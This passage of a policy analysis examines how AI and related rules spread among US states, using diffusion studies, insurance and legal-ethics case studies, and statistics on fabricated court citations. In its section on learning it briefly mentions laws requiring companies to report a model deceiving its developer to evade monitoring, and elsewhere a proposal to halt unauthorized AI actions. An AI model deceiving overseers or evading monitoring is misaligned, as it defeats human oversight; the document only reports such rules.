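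Cities suited the purpose because the four mechanisms should leave different geographical traces. A city can learn from places anywhere in its state, but it loses restaurant customers only to places within driving distance. Shipan and Volden also assumed that cities imitate bigger ones. Their measures were:

- for learning, the share of the state's population living in places that already had the restriction
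- for competition, the combined population of cities within about ten miles that lacked the restriction, divided by the city's own population
- for imitation, or emulation, whether the nearest bigger city in the state had the restriction
- for coercion, whether the state had its own law on the subject, and whether state law preempted local ones, meaning that it barred or limited them

The equation also included the city's size, income, education and form of government, the state's smoking rate and tobacco industry, and a separate term for each year. The table shows how the odds of adoption changed with each measure. The last two columns show the published coefficients converted into percentages.

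| Change | Each mechanism tested alone | All four together | All four, measured two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning: 10 more percentage points of the state's population covered | +49% | +38% | +28% |
| Competition: a typical (one standard deviation) rise in the population nearby without the rule | −33% | −26% | −21% |
| Imitation: nearest bigger city has the rule | about triple | +58% | +28% |
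| Coercion: state has its own law | −26% | −29% | −34% |
| Coercion: state law preempts local ones | −94% | −94% | −94% |

The estimated effect of imitation shrank the most when the analysis included the other mechanisms. Much of what had looked like copying a bigger neighbour was part of a wider pattern across the state. Studies that test one mechanism at a time, as most earlier ones did, are therefore likely to overestimate its effect.

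The last column shows how long each effect lasts. Shipan and Volden expected imitation to fade soonest, since a city that wants to look like a leader will either act quickly or find another way to look like one. They expected learning and competition to last longer, because evidence that a policy works stays useful for years and competition continues as long as the city next door has no ban. The results fit this. Using measures from two years earlier cut the imitation coefficient by nearly half, from 0.46 to 0.24, while the coefficients for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. But the two imitation estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.16 and 0.18, so the fading could partly be noise.

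City size also mattered. If the nearest bigger city had the policy, the odds of adoption were 59% higher for a city of 50,000 people and 34% higher for a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million. Larger cities responded more to the share of the state already covered. Competition from an equally large neighbour had no effect once both cities had about 147,000 people. Large and small cities were equally vulnerable to preemption.

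The measure of learning is the most debatable. It records how much opportunity a city had to learn, but not whether the earlier restrictions had worked. Shipan and Volden defend it by arguing that cities rarely repealed these laws and that health research had found them effective, so anyone who looked would have seen a success. Most AI rules do not yet have comparable evidence. The measure could also pick up a shared shock within one state. If a health charity campaigned in every Californian city at once, adoptions there would rise together and be counted as learning.

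The preemption result is the most secure because it is very large and hardly changes across versions of the equation. But the threat of preemption can temporarily have the opposite effect. Shipan and Volden cite North Carolina, which gave its local governments three months to pass smoking regulations before a preemptive state law blocked new ones. They passed 89 in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before.

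### Studies of AI legislation

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, ran an event history analysis on AI laws in the fifty states. They used the National Conference of State Legislatures' database, which listed 181 bills from 2018 to 2022. States had enacted 27 of them.

The equation had 15 explanatory variables. Six were economic or social: income per person, unemployment, the size of the state's economy, national inflation, life expectancy and the share of adults with a degree. Five were political, including the governor's party, the legislature's ideology and whether Democrats controlled the whole state government. The rest were the year, the number of earlier AI bills in the state, and two measures of diffusion. One was whether a bordering state had adopted an AI law by the previous year,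 and the other was whether an ideologically similar state had done so.

Neither kind of neighbour made a detectable difference. States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators did not want to seem supportive of a job-destroying technology in hard times. Adoption became more likely as time went on, and there was weaker evidence that large economies and full Democratic control also made it more likely.

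Inflation is a doubtful part of that explanation. The figure is national, so it is the same for every state in a given year, and with only five or six yearly values, researchers cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Unemployment has a similar problem, because it jumped in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short.

The finding on neighbours is weak evidence too. With at most 27 adoptions and 15 variables, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and estimates from the early years of a policy often change as more states adopt it. The study also defined AI policy very broadly, counting both a 2020 Utah law that set up an AI partnership between universities and business and a Colorado measure on how state agencies use facial recognition. A law like Utah's probably wouldn't lead a neighbouring state to pass one like Colorado's.

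In the Niskanen Center's podcast *Making AI policy* (August 2025), Parinandi acknowledged that the study was already dated and that measures of neighbours' adoptions can make simultaneous work look like influence. He thought that states were not yet passing copycat laws, but he expected more ordinary diffusion in the coming years. Less than six weeks later, California enacted its frontier AI law, and New York then used it to rewrite its own.

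The same study found a clearer pattern in how individual legislators voted. On bills to protect consumers from AI, Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote yes, though 84% of Republicans still did. On other AI bills, mostly about economic development, the parties did not differ consistently. This suggests that ideologically similar states could come to influence each other more on rules that restrict companies.

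*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a more recent analysis from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, examined 385 AI bills to see which kinds of state introduced many of them. It gives the period as January 2023 to October 2025 in one place and as the 2025 session in another. It used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome instead of estimating a separate effect for each condition. The conditions were the age of the population, income per person, poverty, the governor's party and the way the state usually votes.

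Many bills appeared in states with a Democratic-leaning electorate and a younger population, and in states with high income and a Democratic governor. New York, California and Illinois, the three states that now have frontier laws, fit both descriptions. Few bills appeared in states with Republican-leaning electorates, in states with older and poorer populations, or in states with older populations and Republican governors.

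None of the conditions concerned what other states had done, so the analysis could not have detected diffusion even if legislators had copied all 385 bills from elsewhere. It is still useful for a forecast because it identifies the shared traits that a study of diffusion would need to rule out as explanations.

A state that introduces a bill also may not pass it. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), a follow-up by the same team with data to October 20, 2025, reports that 44 of 114 bills on responsible governance (39%) had become law. The figure was 15.5% for transparency bills and lower still for bills protecting individuals. Richer and better-educated states had higher failure rates, so the states that introduce the most bills are not necessarily the most likely to pass them. Most of the transparency bills were still pending when the data ended, and the team plans to repeat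 the analysis with results from the 2026 sessions.

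## How a rule's cost and clarity affect its spread

The same states may adopt one policy within months and ignore another for decades, a difference that studies of who adopts first do not explain. Some researchers therefore compare policies instead of states, asking whether a policy's own features, such as its cost and how easily officials can understand it, explain how fast and how far it spreads. AI conduct rules vary widely in these features. Telling lawyers to keep up with technology costs a court almost nothing, while requiring outside audits of AI companies is expensive and likely to meet opposition.

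### Five attributes of a policy

The sociologist Everett Rogers studied how new products and practices spread, and he named five attributes that affect whether people take them up. Federalism in America's *Policy Diffusion*, an encyclopedia entry, applies them to policies. A rule that makes companies tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot can illustrate all five:

- Relative advantage is how much better the policy seems than what it would replace. The chatbot rule offers little if consumer law already bans the deception.
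- Compatibility is how well it fits existing practice. A state with many disclosure rules can easily add another.
- Complexity is how hard it is to understand and apply. Officials would have to decide what counts as a chatbot.
- Trialability is how easily a state can test it on a small scale, for example on its own agencies' chatbots.
- Observability is how visible the results are to others. Anyone can see the notice on the screen, but not whether it helped.

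Makse and Volden (2011), in *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations*, applied this scheme to 27 criminal justice policies that spread among the states between 1973 and 2002. They found that relative advantage, compatibility, complexity and other attributes affected both the chance of adoption and how much geography and learning mattered. This means that c, the weight of other states' choices in the previous section's event history equation, differs from policy to policy, and a value estimated from state lotteries may be wrong for AI rules.

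Few well-funded companies lobby against new sentencing laws, so the results from criminal justice may understate how much a rule's cost matters when it regulates an industry.

Complexity also limits what one state can learn from another, and McCann (2014), in *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns*, gives a mathematical reason. She borrows a model in which a policy is a point p on a line, such as the number of days a company has to report an incident. The outcome changes along the line with a steady drift, μ, plus random variation, σ². Suppose one state has tried policy p₀ and got outcome y₀. For a second state considering policy p:

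expected outcome = y₀ + μ × (p − p₀)

variance of the outcome = σ² × |p − p₀|

If the variance σ² is zero, the policy area is simple, and a state that knows the drift can work out the result of any policy from one example. McCann's illustration of a complex area uses a variance of 3.5. If we assume a drift of 1, moving half a unit away from the tested policy should improve the outcome by 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 1.3, more than twice the expected gain. A cautious state then has good reason to copy the tested text closely or leave the subject alone.

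### Public attention and outside pressure

Sean Nicholson-Crotty's *The Politics of Diffusion* (2009) compared 57 policies by complexity and salience (how much public attention the subject gets). It counted a policy as fast-spreading if more than half of its eventual adopters acted in the first third of the period between the first adoption and the last. High salience could speed the spread of simple policies, but complex ones still needed expert work, however much attention they got.

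Under this measure, a law can count as fast even if most states never pass it. Only eleven states passed laws requiring deposits on bottles, but these laws count as fast because the first passed in 1971 and ten of the eleven states had one by 1986. A forecast therefore needs to estimate both how quickly the adopting states act and how many states will eventually adopt.

*Policy Diffusion Speed* (2022) repeated the analysis with the much larger SPID database. Complexity again lowered the effect of salience, but the size of the reduction varied widely among the database's collections, so applying a number from these studies to AI rules would be unwise. Researchers have also usually coded complexity by subject, so that every health care policy counts as complex. A one-line AI disclosure rule and a compulsory audit would then get the same score.

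Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, studied 81 policies with an equation that adds one term to Gray's:

A(t+1) − A(t) = (a + b × A(t)) × (L − A(t))

As before, b measures influence between states. The new coefficient, a, measures outside pressure that reaches every state at once, such as a federal mandate or a national scandal. If b dominates, the running total of adoptions follows an S-curve. If a dominates, adoptions are most frequent at the start and then slow, so the running total follows what Boushey calls an R-shaped curve.

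He found that simple policies with broad appeal, such as child welfare laws, spread faster than complex and costly regulation, such as licensing requirements for professions. Licensing requirements provoke the people they would bind and hardly interest anyone else. Frontier AI laws may have the same problem when the public is not paying attention.

### Technology training for lawyers

Comparing rules on the same subject that differ in cost is a better test of cost's effect than comparing laws on bottles with laws on child abuse. Compulsory technology training is the closest match to the duty of technology competence, since both concern lawyers' skills and usually need approval from the same courts, but training requires a set number of hours.

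Florida was the first state to require technology training for lawyers, in 2016, at three hours every three years, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. North Carolina followed in 2018 with an hour a year. New York's requirement is narrower. Since July 2023, its lawyers have had to take an hour on cybersecurity, privacy and data protection every two years. No other state had such a requirement when New York adopted it, according to the ABA Journal's *New York is first state to require CLE course in cybersecurity*. California began requiring an hour on technology every three years in 2025. New Jersey's high court added its own requirement of one credit every two years to the court rules in March 2026, according to New Jersey Courts' *Notice and Order* (2026).

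At least five states adopted that rule in ten years, which means about 1% of the states without it adopted it each year. For the competence duty, the average was 16% a year between 2013 and 2021.

The gap fits the theory, but the training takes only an hour or so a year, so cost can hardly be the whole explanation. States also had no model technology training requirement to copy. When the ABA revised its model rule on continuing education in 2017, it let technology courses count towards lawyers' ethics hours, as Rosenof describes, but did not ask states to require them separately. And a few states, including Michigan and Massachusetts, have no general training requirement to which they could add an hour.

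New Jersey chose the opposite combination, requiring training without adopting the comment, and clarity was probably a reason. A lawyer knows whether she has taken a one-hour course, but not whether she has kept sufficiently "abreast" of relevant technology. The state's bar association preferred the course requirement, which imposed a small and definite burden.

A rule can be simple without being clear, and clarity isn't among Rogers's five attributes. The ABA's phrase is short and easy to copy, but it gives lawyers no test to apply. In *The Duty of Technological Competence and Alabama Lawyers*, Browning defends this vagueness as deliberate. He argues that which technology is relevant depends on the practice, so an estate planner who knows nothing about e-discovery tools is not incompetent, and that any specific list would soon be out of date. Rosenof thinks the vagueness exposes lawyers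 to unpredictable discipline. She would delete the phrase and have states require training instead.

The vagueness probably helped the rule spread, though both have a point about lawyers' practice. Courts could adopt the phrase without settling what it meant. Delaware, the first adopter, left the details to a commission on law and technology, which its supreme court set up in July 2013 to publish guidance.

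### Data-breach notification

California's legislature passed the first data-breach notification law in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. It requires businesses to tell Californians when someone may have obtained certain unencrypted personal data about them. States can typically enforce such laws with fines or lawsuits. Complying is expensive because a company has to investigate the breach and contact everyone affected, and it also faces bad publicity. If cost alone determined how quickly rules spread, these laws would have spread slowly.

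For two years, no other state followed California in requiring companies to notify people whose data had been exposed. Then, in February 2005, news broke that ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, had let criminals posing as customers obtain records on about 145,000 people. The company at first notified only Californians, because only California required it to, and people in other states could see that they lacked this protection. More than 20 states passed notification laws that year, over 40% of those that did not yet have one. About half the states had one by spring 2006, and the last two, South Dakota and Alabama, passed theirs in March 2018.

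In Rogers's terms, the scandal made the law's relative advantage obvious and its results observable. Complying with each further law also cost less, because a national company that already had a procedure for notifying Californians could extend it to Texans, though differences between the laws added work. The incident reports that frontier AI laws require could have an effect similar to the scandal's, but only if the public hears about the incidents.

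### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the states' insurance regulators, approved a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. A committee with regulators from 15 states issued it, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. The bulletin makes the modest legal point that existing insurance law, including the bans on unfair trade practices, applies to decisions insurers make with AI.

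Complying with the NAIC's model bulletin on AI takes insurers significant work. Regulators expect a written AI programme that covers governance, notice to consumers, internal controls and outside vendors (Quarles, *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin*, 2025). Hilton reported on the burden four months after the NAIC's vote (*7 states adopt AI rules; insurer compliance called ‘significant lift’*, 2024).

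States still adopted it quickly, with few or no material changes. The dated list from NAIC (2026) shows 24 states and the District of Columbia as of May 1, 2026. The table leaves out the District, as the earlier table for lawyers did.

| Period | States without the bulletin at the start | Adoptions | Adoption hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 2025 | 30 | 4 | 13% |
| January to April 2026 | 26 | 0 | 0% |

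This is close to Boushey's R-shaped curve. If b is zero and every adoption came from the NAIC's outside influence, two equations describe the first two years, with the ceiling L now counted in states:

20 = a × L

4 = a × (L − 20)

Subtracting the second from the first gives 16 = 20a, so a is 0.8 and L is 25. With these values, the curve was almost at its ceiling by the end of 2025, and less than one further adoption would be expected in 2026. The fit is not evidence for the curve, because two observations can always fit two unknowns. The absence of adoptions in early 2026 is weak independent evidence for it, but *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) reports that an NAIC representative said that spring that several other states were considering similar measures, which is evidence against it.

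The ceiling on adoption looks low partly because the count leaves out California, Colorado, New York and Texas, which have their own insurance rules or guidance and may see no need for the NAIC's text. If they are included, the total is 28, and it passed half the states in February 2025.

Insurance also lets us compare lighter and heavier versions of a rule. Of those 28 states, 27 issued bulletins, letters or similar guidance. Colorado is the only one the NAIC lists for a formal regulation, which took effect three weeks before the NAIC approved its bulletin. The commissioners have not agreed to write a binding model law either. Hilton (2025) reported in *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* that they were divided on whether to go ahead.

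The insurers' costs may not be the main reason the bulletin spread as it did. A commissioner can issue a bulletin on her own authority, whereas a model law has to pass each state's legislature. The theory of attributes tends to treat cost as one thing, but the burdens of complying with a rule and adopting it fall on different people. The bulletin was fairly demanding for insurers but very easy for commissioners to issue, and it spread the way easily adopted rules do.

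### The four rules compared

The times below run from the date when the ABA, the NAIC or the first state approved the text.

| Rule | Author | Cost to those bound | Penalty | Time to half the states | Ceiling so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of technology competence | ABA | None that is new, on the ABA's reading | None of its own | Just over 4 years | 41 states |
| Compulsory technology training | Individual states | From 20 minutes to an hour a year | Lawyers who miss their hours can lose the right to practise until they make them up | Not reached in 10 years | At least 5 states |
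| Data-breach notification | California's legislature | Investigation and notices after a breach | Fines or lawsuits | About 3½ years | 50 states |
| Insurance AI bulletin | NAIC | A written AI programme and records to support it | None of its own; existing insurance law applies | Not reached by May 2026 | 24 states, or 28 with states' own rules |

Among the rules in the table, a rule's burden predicts very little about how far it spreads. The rule with the heaviest penalties is the only one that reached every state, while the one that takes an hour a year or less has barely spread. The two rules backed by a national professional body spread well without a scandal. But in both cases where two versions covered the same subject, the one that was easier to adopt spread further. The comment spread further than the training requirement, and the bulletin spread further than binding regulation.

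Four rules are too few to separate these influences, since they differ in author, adopting institution and year. They are still evidence against forecasts that rank AI rules by compliance cost alone. Most states could adopt an expensive AI statute if some event made its benefits plain, but the timing of such an event is nearly impossible to predict. In January 2005, an observer who had seen one adopter and then two years without another would have had little reason to expect half the states to follow within 15 months.

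### Whether the competence duty changed conduct

A count of adoptions doesn't show whether lawyers behave differently, and the disciplinary record provides little evidence either. Rosenof collected decisions in which courts expected technological skill of lawyers. Several predate the ABA's 2012 vote, including a 2010 Missouri ruling that lawyers must use reasonable efforts to search jurors' litigation history online. Others rest on different duties. For example, an Illinois lawyer was suspended for five months for posting a video of an undercover drug purchase by his client, which is mainly a failure to protect the client.

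The case that looks most like discipline for technological incompetence is *Disciplinary Counsel v. Valenti*, which the Ohio Supreme Court decided in 2021. The disciplinary board found that Kimberly Valenti was not "sufficiently technologically competent". It recommended a six-month suspension, which she would not have to serve if she met conditions including six hours of training in office management. But her failings were late filings and a deposition booked for the same day as a hearing. Browning points out that plenty of lawyers keep a paper diary, and he rightly blames poor organisation more than a lack of software skills.

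The Delaware Court of Chancery relied on the comment more directly in *James v. National Financial* (2014). A lawyer had to hand over data from his client's loan software and twice produced inaccurate information because he had not selected all the required fields when exporting it. He said he was not good with computers. The court cited Delaware's version of Comment 8 and rejected the excuse, adding that a lawyer who cannot master the technology should hire someone who can. However, this was a dispute over evidence, not a disciplinary proceeding.

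Such cases give only weak support to the fear that the comment would end careers. The comment may still have had an effect, because bars handle some complaints privately and a lawyer may take a course or hire a consultant without a court learning of it. Discipline is too rare to measure that effect, but states adopted the duty at different times, which would in principle allow another test. If the duty changed conduct, rejected electronic filings or accidental disclosures should have fallen sooner in the states that adopted it first.

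Rare enforcement also helps to explain why the duty spread. Lawyers had little reason to resist a duty that seemed unlikely to be used against them, so its 41 adoptions are poor evidence that states would accept an enforceable rule with the same aim. Rosenof reads the duty as advice, because Model Rule 1.1 says that a lawyer "shall" provide competent representation, while the comment says only that a lawyer "should" keep abreast.

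Guidance can gain force after states adopt it, and this is happening faster in insurance than in law. Insurance regulators routinely examine companies, while bar authorities mostly wait for complaints. In 2026, 12 states tried out a common set of questions about insurers' AI, such as what a system is for and what data it was trained on. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) notes that the questions are neither a new law nor a rating system, though insurers may now have to show how they govern AI instead of just saying that they do. Eight of the 12 states had adopted the bulletin, two had rules of their own, and Florida and Louisiana had neither.

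Connecticut adopted the bulletin within three months of the NAIC's vote. In December 2026 it proposed to go beyond the bulletin by having insurers test their underwriting and claims systems continually and have a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI, according to Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*.

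## Learning: copying what worked

A rule spreads by learning when a government draws on the experience of others. For this to happen, the earlier rule must have been in force long enough to have effects, and people elsewhere must be able to see them. Connecticut, by contrast, could draw on nearly three years of its own experience with the insurance bulletin when it made its proposal.

### How results elsewhere change an estimate

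Researchers often model learning as a change in belief. A legislature starts with an uncertain estimate of a rule's net benefit, meaning its benefits minus its costs. It observes results in states that already have the rule, revises the estimate, and adopts the rule if the new figure is above zero. If the uncertainty follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the revision is:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (average result elsewhere − old estimate)

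w = v ÷ (v + s² ÷ n)

Here v is the variance of the legislature's old estimate, s² is the variance of one state's result around the rule's true effect, and n is the number of states with results. The weight w is close to one when the legislature is unsure and the results are clear, and close to zero when the legislature is sure or the results are noisy.

Suppose a legislature expects a rule to do $2 million a year more harm than good, with a standard deviation of $2 million. It therefore sees about a 16% chance that the rule is worth having. Four other states then report an average net benefit of $3 million. The table shows the results for different amounts of noise and doubt. All the figures are invented.

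| Legislature's uncertainty (standard deviation) | Noise in each state's result (standard deviation) | Weight w | New estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $2 million | 0.80 | +$2.0 million | Adopts |
| $2 million | $20 million | 0.04 | −$1.8 million | Does not adopt |
| $0.5 million | $2 million | 0.20 | −$1.0 million | Does not adopt |

In the second row, the results are so noisy that they barely change the estimate. It would take 67 states reporting the same average to turn the estimate positive, whereas one state would be enough if the results were as clear as in the first row. The formula can also overstate how much evidence the states provide, because it assumes that their errors are independent. If all four measured the benefit in the same flawed way, they would provide little more evidence than one.

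The legislature in the third row sees clear results but was nearly certain beforehand that the rule was harmful. *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?* (Gilardi 2010) illustrates this with three politicians who disagree about whether tax cuts raise revenue. All three see the same ten results, which are clearly favourable on average, and respond to them rationally. The committed sceptic still expects a loss, though a smaller one, while the politician with no firm view now leans slightly towards expecting a gain.

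Values can also block learning. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) assume that governments care about a policy's ideological position as well as its benefits. Under that assumption, evidence sways moderate governments but doesn't change what ideologically extreme governments do. In another version of the model, each government learns only from its own trials. The two versions produce such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

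Learning can also slow a rule's spread. A legislature that expects much better evidence next year has a reason to wait, even if it currently estimates that the rule would be slightly beneficial.

### Evidence that governments copy successes

The best-known study of learning among American states is Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006), which examines the Children's Health Insurance Program. Congress created it in 1997 and let each state design its own version. Volden compared pairs of states year by year from 1998 to 2001 and found that states were more likely to copy programmes that had succeeded, for instance by reducing the share of poor children without insurance, than programmes that were failing. States also tended to follow those with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just neighbouring ones.

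Success mattered more for changes that cut a programme's costs than for changes that raised them, and more for changes made by legislatures than by agencies. If the same holds for AI, evidence of results will matter more for statutes than for guidance such as the insurance bulletin, which 20 states adopted in 2024 before there was much time to see its effects.

The study used the pairs design, and Boehmke described that design's bias three years later. As in other comparisons of real adoptions, what looks like influence may be the result of shared traits.

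An experiment avoids these problems because the researchers decide who sees which evidence. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Butler, Volden and colleagues (2015) surveyed local officials across the United States and described commercial zoning and home foreclosure policies that other communities had tried. Both policies involved the kind of government intervention that liberals tend to favour. The researchers varied whether the description called the policy a success or a failure, and whether Republicans or Democrats had adopted it. They then asked whether the official wanted to learn more.

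Without such cues, conservatives were less interested than liberals. When told that the policy had succeeded or that Republicans had tried it, conservatives were as interested as liberals had been without the cues, and about two-thirds wanted to know more. Asking for information takes an official almost no effort, though, so the experiment is better evidence about who will look at a policy than about who will adopt it. It also used only left-leaning policies, so it didn't test whether liberals are equally open to conservative policies that succeeded.

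Republican states have had neither cue for frontier AI laws. The three states that have passed one all had Democratic governors, and none yet had a record of results. A law in a Republican state might therefore interest other Republican states more than a fourth law in a Democratic state would.

Learning may also show up in public debate before any law passes. Gilardi, Shipan and Wueest (2018), in *Policy Diffusion: The Issue-Definition Stage*, analysed more than 52,000 newspaper paragraphs about smoking restrictions, published in 49 states between 1996 and 2013. They used software to sort the paragraphs by topic, then looked at which laws had already passed in the states that each state usually follows. Those earlier laws predicted how much newspapers discussed practical consequences, such as the effect on bars and restaurants, but not how much they discussed personal freedom or health.

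That is what one would expect if people were learning, since they can see from another state's ban whether restaurants lose customers, but not how much freedom is worth. By the same reasoning, legislators who are learning from California should be discussing what its law cost companies and what the published safety documents revealed when they hold hearings on AI bills. Those who cite only the number of states with a law are probably emulating.

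### Learning about the politics

Politicians also want to know whether a bill can pass and whether its sponsors will suffer for it. Gilardi tested this with cuts to unemployment benefits in 18 rich democracies. Such cuts are politically dangerous. In a 1996 survey in 13 of these countries, only 22.5% of people on average wanted the government to spend less on the unemployed.

The data consisted of 3,332 observations, each of a pair of countries in one year. Gilardi asked whether how likely a government was to cut benefits after another country had done so depended on changes in that country's unemployment and its governing party's share of the vote during the same electoral term.

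When the analysis ignored which parties were in power, neither measure made a detectable difference. The effects appeared only after Gilardi separated left-wing and right-wing governments:

- A government made up entirely of left-wing parties was about seven percentage points more likely to follow a country where unemployment had fallen than one where it had risen.
- A government made up entirely of right-wing parties was about four points more likely to follow a country where the governing party had gained votes than one where it had lost them.

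Gilardi argues that right-wing governments already believed in the cuts and mainly needed to know that they could survive them politically, while left-wing governments doubted that the cuts worked and needed evidence that they did. This is plausible, but Gilardi could not measure either side's prior beliefs and assumed that they followed from ideology.

Left-wing governments were less likely to copy cuts that had been associated with electoral success, which is harder to explain. Gilardi suggests that this may be because good results on both measures were rare, occurring in only 18.7% of observations, so governments usually had to choose which measure to rely on.

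Most of these countries cut benefits at some point, so some of the apparent copying was surely coincidence. But a general trend towards cuts would not easily explain why left-wing and right-wing governments responded to different kinds of news. The finding is also a reason for caution about studies that report no diffusion of AI laws on average. If Democrats and Republicans respond to different evidence, or to the same evidence in opposite ways, an average over all states can hide both responses.

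Political evidence is available much sooner than evidence about effects. By the time Illinois acted in July 2026, its politicians knew that two governors had signed frontier AI laws. They knew less about whether supporting such laws would lose them votes, because California and New York would not hold their first regular legislative elections after passing the laws until that November.

### A timing test for AI laws

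A legislature cannot have learned from the effects of another jurisdiction's rule if it voted before that rule took effect. Comparing the two dates can therefore rule out this kind of learning, but if the vote came later, the dates show only that learning was possible.

New York's frontier law takes effect in January 2027, so Illinois could not have learned from results there when it legislated in 2026. California's law had been in force since January 2026, which gave Illinois about six months to see whether companies published the required documents. That was hardly long enough to judge whether the law had made anyone safer. Neither state had produced any results on the independent audits that Illinois added.

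The data-breach laws of 2005 pass easily, because California's law had been in force for 19 months when the ChoicePoint scandal broke.

States that want to learn from Illinois's law will have to wait. According to Morrison Foerster, the first audits are due in 2028 at the earliest, and the state's first public report on safety incidents is due in 2029. The report will combine incidents and remove names, which will make it harder for other states to tell what the law changed.

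Even from a full record, legislators may learn little about whether these laws prevent the disasters they are meant to prevent. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of such a disaster is 1% if the law does nothing and 0.5% if it works. The chance of five years without a disaster is then 95.1% in the first case and 97.5% in the second. A legislator who began 50% confident that the law works would be only 50.6% confident after five years without a disaster.

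Smaller incidents will be more common and so more informative. Companies must report, for example, when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. But a rise in reports could mean that models are getting more dangerous or that companies are getting better at noticing incidents, and a legislature elsewhere would find it hard to tell which.

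### Fabricated citations in court filings

Learning is more plausible for rules against citing invented cases, because the mistakes appear in dated public documents and a judge or opponent can check them. The researcher Damien Charlotin also tracks them in a database, which held 2,334 cases worldwide as of November 23, 2026 (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

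The count seems to have started falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, then 117 in the fourth quarter up to late November. But the fall may not be real, so it may not show that the new rules are working.

Entries are added late to the database, as they are to the list of states with the lawyers' duty. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. The latest total includes 944 cases from before 2026, so about a quarter of those were missing when the year ended. If only a fifth of the cases from the third quarter of 2026 are missing, the true number for that quarter is 470, which is higher than the first quarter's.

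If the fall is real, rules are only one possible cause. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on legal AI, reports that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. These findings weaken Charlotin's explanation only somewhat, because newer models had replaced GPT-5.1, released in 2025, by the time the count began to fall.

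The errors may also have become harder to spot. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that they are now often false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A search is enough to show that a case does not exist, but finding a false quotation requires reading the real case.

US judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI in filings, ranging from bans to compulsory disclosure, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that judges have increased sanctions because they found that earlier, lighter ones did not deter people.

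The count of cases can't settle whether a rule works, because it is not a rate. Charlotin includes only decisions in which a court addressed invented material, so the count misses fake citations that nobody caught. No one knows how many filings used AI without a problem, but that number is probably growing. In a survey cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. A rule could even raise the count at first by making judges check citations more carefully.

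A single state would also struggle to learn much from its own figures. The legal software company Vaquill (2026) counted 361 American entries involving lawyers from January to mid-October 2026, or about seven per state if spread evenly. If a rule cut a state's expected number from seven to five, chance could easily hide the difference, since a count that small typically varies by two or three from year to year.

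Pooling cases across states would make a rule's effect easier to detect. Suppose half the states had a rule that cut cases by a quarter, and the two halves were otherwise alike. We would expect about 180 cases in the states without the rule and about 135 in the states with it. Chance typically produces a gap of only about 18 between groups of that size, so a gap of 45 would stand out. A national body could therefore detect an effect that no single court could detect from its own docket.

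In practice the two halves would differ. Courts tend to write rules after a bad run of cases, and the next year's count would probably fall even without a rule. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, also found in a sample of 114 cases that the lawyers caught citing invented cases overwhelmingly work alone or in small firms, so a state with many solo and small-firm lawyers would have more of these cases under any rule.

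One way around this is to compare lawyers with people who represent themselves in the same courts. Vaquill's tally has 587 American entries for lawyers and 885 for people who represent themselves. A bar's conduct rules bind only the lawyers, so if the rules worked, lawyers' cases should fall relative to the others after a state adopted them. A court filing rule binds both groups, so testing one would require a comparison with courts that had no such rule. The Fifth Circuit could be used for that comparison, because it considered requiring filers to certify how they had used AI but decided against it.

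## Emulation: copying respected authors and peers

In the 1930s many states passed "fair trade" laws, which let manufacturers set minimum retail prices. Few of these states held hearings, and several misprints in California's original law reappeared in other states' versions. A legislature that had looked closely at how the law worked in California would probably have noticed the misprints. These states seem to have emulated California, adopting its law without evidence of its effects.

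### Why officials copy without evidence

Copying saves work. An AI bill has to define the technology, the companies it covers and the decisions it affects, and a mistake in any of these definitions can open a loophole. A small agency may not employ anyone who can write them well.

Officials who cannot evaluate a rule may still be able to judge whether its author is trustworthy. Copying a respected author also gives them someone to share the blame if the rule turns out badly. Unlike a court that wrote its own text, a court that adopted the ABA's can point out that national experts recommended it.

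Officials may also worry that their state will look out of date. This pressure should grow as a rule spreads, because a state that is one of 40 without the rule attracts little attention, while one of the last ten may look negligent. The Texas bar groups pointed to the number of earlier adopters when they urged the change in 2018. Yet none of the ten remaining states adopted the duty of technology competence between 2022 and 2025, when this pressure should have been strongest.

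These motives lead to different behaviour. A government that wants to save work will copy any good text available, even if no other state has adopted it. A government that fears appearing to lag behind others cares how many states have a rule, but may be willing to write its own.

### Telling emulation from learning

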